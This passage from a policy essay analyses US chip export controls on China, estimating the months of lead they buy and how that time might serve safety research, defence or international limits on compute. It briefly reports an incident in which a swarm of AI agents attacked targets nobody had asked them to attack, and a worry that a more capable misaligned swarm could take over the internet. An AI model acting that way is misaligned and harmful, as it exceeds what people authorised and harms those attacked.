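McGuire never expected the controls to stop China from making a good model in 2025, when a developer could still build one with relatively few chips. He compares the policy to slowly boiling a frog, because the same shortage of chips holds developers back more as leading models need more compute. He also points out that Chinese companies themselves say they lack compute.

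The Council on Foreign Relations article that supports keeping the controls generously assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output of compute would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If Chinese developers' compute grew 2.5-fold a year while leading American developers' grew fourfold, the gap would widen by two to three months each year, by the delay formula.

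That hasn't happened so far. Supporters can reply that smuggling, renting and distillation have hidden the effect, and McGuire admits that the controls have loopholes. The reply is reasonable, but unless supporters also say when the effect should appear, almost no evidence could count against their theory.

McGuire makes a testable prediction that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough domestic compute for a leading training run in any reasonable time. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since GPT-4, one at the end of 2027 would require about 4 × 10²⁸ calculations. Finishing it in three months would take about 13 million H100s, and ChinaTalk found 1.8 million in all of China. At that growth rate, the prediction would probably come true. But models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and if that continued, China would need far fewer chips.

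Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how far enforcement could still widen the gap in compute. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and an end to H200 licences, would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. The figures for 2030 also depend on how well Chinese chip production goes.

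| Ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2030 | Chinese production disappoints | Chinese production succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Washington sells China access through US cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 | 5 |

In the delay formula, doubling the ratio in 2027 adds two to three months to the gap. By 2030, the choice between the two policies makes a difference of four to six months if Chinese chip production falls short, but only about two if it succeeds. On these figures, the effect of the controls grows only as long as China struggles to make its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese chip independence until the late 2030s.

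Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure the American lead, while looser controls would leave China competitive near the frontier.

### The case that adaptation has already undermined them

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that developers adapt to the shortage instead of stopping. DeepSeek, for example, saved memory, used synthetic data, and released a strong model at far lower cost than its American competitors. Smuggling has also grown faster than the agencies meant to stop it. Chatham House expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and would add limits on cloud access and on the use of finished models.

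On this view, the pressure that makes chips scarce also drives investment in ways of doing without them, so the controls' effect should fade with time. The narrowing gap is the best evidence for this view. AI Frontiers similarly concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they might have made it harder to serve users.

Adaptation has a limit, however. American developers can use the same memory-saving methods on many more chips, so Chinese inventions give China an advantage only while they stay secret, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Chatham House's example of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro, an advanced phone that appeared in 2023 despite the sanctions, is also limited evidence that China can adapt, because a phone needs one small chip while a leading model needs tens of thousands of large ones.

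Under Jensen Huang, Nvidia argued that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that supports this. If Huang is right, the controls could gain several months now and lose them again in the 2030s. Huang resigned in November 2026 and was back by early December, but Nvidia had meanwhile stopped shipping H200s to China.

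Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. McGuire could agree and still support the controls, since his aim is the largest possible lead. The real disagreement is over whether the shortage will hurt Chinese developers faster than they can adapt.

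### Seventeen nuclear programmes and one Chinese AI industry

The delay is just as hard to observe in the nuclear record, but Hymans had 17 programmes to compare, and all but Iran's had finished. Kroenig could also compare countries that received sensitive help with countries that did not. For chips, China is the only large target of denial, and its case is still unfolding. There is also no similar country that could buy chips freely after 2022 to compare it with.

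Nuclear projects were already failing more often before the controls on them became serious, and Chinese models already trailed before the chip controls began in October 2022. Crediting denial with everything that followed would therefore exaggerate its effect in both cases.

AI offers more measurements than a nuclear programme, which usually yields only one date, that of the first test. Chinese developers release models every few weeks, and the US government changes its chip rules on known dates, so a researcher can check whether the gap changed after a particular rule, allowing some months for training.

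The rule on rented chips should be the best test so far, because it could remove a large share of China's compute at once. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that chips rented abroad could make up a third of China's compute by the end of 2027. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. A listed company has little reason to invent such bad news for its shareholders.

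If compute matters as much as the formula implies, the gap should begin to widen in the months after the grace period ends on 17 February 2027. The predicted delay from a complete cut-off is one to seven months. An effect near the bottom of that range would be hard to detect, because analysts measuring the same models already differ by several months.

Even a clear widening of the gap could have more than one cause. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the gap could grow through 2027 because of tighter access to Nvidia chips and new efforts to limit distillation. If both happen at once, it will be difficult to tell which slowed China down.

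## What the time is worth once it has been bought

A government that is still years from a bomb can change its mind, or lose power to one that never wanted a bomb. Brazil returned to civilian rule seven years into its project and gave the project up five years later. Some of the nuclear programmes that denial slows will therefore never finish.

Hymans's list gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The ten projects that began in or after 1970 add up to 159 years of work, and six of them were abandoned, about one for every 26 years of work. At that rate, a project that needs seven years has a 24 per cent chance of ending before it succeeds, and one that needs 17 years has a 48 per cent chance. None of the seven early projects was abandoned, but they add up to only 53 years, so even at the later rate there was about a one-in-eight chance of no abandonments. The calculation probably exaggerates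 the effect of delay, because governments are more likely to give up on projects that are already failing, and because war ended Iraq's project.

Delay also leaves time to negotiate. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Supporters hoped that Iran's politics would change while the agreement lasted, but the United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president.

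### Why AI developers are unlikely to give up

A half-finished bomb programme costs money every year and gives the government no weapon, whereas an AI company can sell each model it finishes, even one six months behind the best. Denying the company chips may make its models worse or its service slower, but the company rarely reaches a point where stopping would save money.

The decision is also spread among many companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. If one company ran out of money and dropped out, its competitors would take over its customers. A Chinese leader who wanted to end the effort would have to stop every company involved.

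Waiting also makes an abandoned training run easier to restart. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer that gives up a run for lack of chips could do the same run five years later with less than half a per cent of the compute. A country that resumed enriching uranium after the same wait would have at least as much work to do as before.

Countries can more plausibly give up particular uses of AI. Klyman and Piliero point to a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and propose a similar pledge on using AI in influence operations. But a government could break such a pledge at any time because it would still have the models.

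### What fits into three to twelve months

Most broad tests in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind, and the chip controls probably account for one to five of those months. AI Frontiers says the policy question is how to use that time, and suggests extending the technical lead or winning more of the market. People worried about dangerous AI would rather spend it on safety research, defences against misuse or negotiating an agreement.

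Safety research probably needs more time than the lead provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers most need to study. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A twelve-month lead would provide only the minimum of that range.

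Checking a company's models can take up much of a short lead. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

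A few months are more useful for defence. In October, Chinese models were six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That is long enough for defenders with early access to a better model to repair many software flaws. Replacing the encryption in a large organisation takes much longer. According to McGuire, the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations on 2 December to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. In 2022, the White House set 2035 as the target for federal agencies to make a similar change to protect against quantum computers.

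The lead gained by withholding chips from Chinese companies does not protect against accidents at American ones. Amodei's main example of danger is an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

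International agreements usually take longer than a year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India came three years after the first deal, and Iran's 2015 agreement came 20 months after an interim one. But a country that is six months ahead when talks begin could still be six months ahead when they end three years later, as long as it keeps advancing.

The lead's value in a negotiation is less clear. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could notify one another before large training runs, much as American and Soviet ships had to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They also suggest sharing safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about electronic locks for nuclear weapons. But both countries could want these measures regardless of which was ahead.

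The most obvious thing the leader can offer in negotiations is access to better chips. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to seek an AI safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which would rule out that offer. He welcomes White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The controls evidently did not prevent this cooperation, though a hotline requires very little of either side.

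### Slowing down to use the lead

A lead gives no extra time for safety work if the leader uses it to build the next model as fast as possible. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps up its own pace. Before the follower catches up, the leader can stop for six months, work at half speed for a year, or work at three-quarters speed for two years. Each choice delays the leader's later models by six months. The length of the lead is therefore the most time the leader can gain by slowing down unilaterally without falling behind, and the chip controls extend it by perhaps one to five months.

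Supporters of the controls can reply that a developer with no lead would not dare to slow down at all. The lead might also last longer than this arithmetic suggests. Chinese developers learn from American models, so if the Americans slowed down, Chinese progress would probably slow too.

To use up its lead safely, a leader also has to know how large that lead is. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles. Nothing comparable would reveal that a rival had reached a critical level of AI. Published estimates of the gap differ by several months. A leader that believed the highest estimate, about eight months, and paused development for six months would fall behind if the true gap were three.

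During 2026 the leading companies began to say publicly that they should slow down. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

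The White House preferred to leave the matter to the companies. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November, Amodei was asking for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, but he still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

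A limit also needs a metric, and Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so limiting it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

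### When AI speeds up the research

While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's estimate from an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the factor as 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better methods must have.

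Methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double while compute grows as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates two to three times as fast. In the delay formula, faster improvement in methods raises *a*, the rate at which the compute requirement falls, and leaves *b*, the growth of compute, unchanged.

Suppose the leader has six times the follower's compute, both quadruple their compute each year, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year. Each side's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, then grows 40-fold a year. The table shows what happens when one or both start making two years' progress in a single year.

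| | Gap | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 months | 6-fold |
| Both speed up | 3 months | 6-fold |
| Only the leader speeds up, for one year | 18 months | 240-fold |

If the leader and the follower both double their pace, the same shortage of chips delays the follower half as long. If the controls had tripled the ratio from two to six, the part of the gap they cause would shrink from about four months to two. But each month would also bring twice as much progress. A six-month lead amounts to about a sixfold advantage in effective compute at the old pace and about a 40-fold advantage at the new one.

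So far, the evidence does not fit the last row. Anthropic has been moving at the faster pace since about October 2025, and if Chinese developers had not sped up too, their models should by now be well over a year behind. Most tests in 2026 still found a gap of four to eight months. Chinese developers may have shared in much of the acceleration, by copying or by using AI in their own research, or METR's index may overstate it. The gap could also be wider if unreleased models were counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's internal models are included.

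Denying chips could make it harder for followers to keep up from here on, because research takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that equation, a developer with a sixth of the leader's research compute and equally productive researchers improves its methods 45 per cent as fast as the leader. If AI does nearly all the research and the developer can run only a sixth as many AI researchers, that figure falls to about 17 per cent. Copying could make up some of the difference.

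Tadepalli also disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and counting that extra compute brings AI's own share below half. A developer without enough chips would be at a disadvantage whether AI or extra compute caused most of the acceleration.

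It is hard to check how much compute contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If that information stays secret, it will help preserve the American lead, but outsiders will know less about how fast that lead is growing.

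A shorter gap most harms plans that depend on people and institutions. Diplomats, legislators and hospitals replacing their encryption will not work twice as fast just because AI research does. Safety research might keep up better if AI can do much of it. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If that also held for safety research, three months would provide three years' worth of labour, but researchers would still need chips for experiments and time to decide whether to trust the results. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the calendar time could shrink again.

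### Limits on a rival and limits on everyone

Denying chips to China leaves American companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. A limit that also bound the leader would postpone dangerous capabilities everywhere, regardless of the size of anyone's lead. Nuclear diplomacy has used both approaches. Supplier countries, some of which have nuclear weapons themselves, refuse to sell centrifuges to other countries. The arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited both sides.

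Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a general limit might work. Each company would record how it used all its chips and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of the compute serves customers. Tadepalli's equation implies that, while the limit lasted, such a cut would slow progress in methods to about 58 per cent of its former rate if research labour stayed the same, or to 30 per cent if labour fell in proportion.

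Some of the differences between chips and fissile material would remain. The compute needed for a given capability would still fall, so a fixed limit on training compute would allow better models every year. But limiting research as well would slow that fall, whereas denying chips to China hardly does, because American companies keep improving their methods and some of the improvements spread. A developer could still rent chips and leave with a finished model, so inspectors would have to monitor how data centres were used, whoever owned them. As in the nuclear case, the limit would have to cover any country that can make its own supply, which for chips may soon include China.

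A general limit on research compute would shrink or reverse other differences between chips and fissile material. If everyone stopped adding compute for research, a hidden stock of a million H100s would stay as important as it was on the day the limit began, much like a hidden store of plutonium. Smuggling would also become more dangerous, because a smuggled cluster could put a cheat in the lead, whereas today it helps a follower catch up by a few months.

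Inspectors would therefore need much better accounts of chips than anyone keeps now. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Six per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100s, ten times the number needed to match GPT-4's training compute in two months.

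Dean and Larsen's scheme would also change the commercial objection. Nvidia loses sales when Washington bars it from China, but under this scheme AI companies could keep buying chips to serve customers. The limit would mainly hurt companies that expected to win by building the best model first. They would have the most reason to cheat, and the strongest argument against a limit that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

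Washington can deny chips without Beijing's consent, but it cannot make Chinese companies follow a general limit. If only American companies obeyed one, slowing down would use up their lead, so a six-month lead would allow six months of delay before China caught up.
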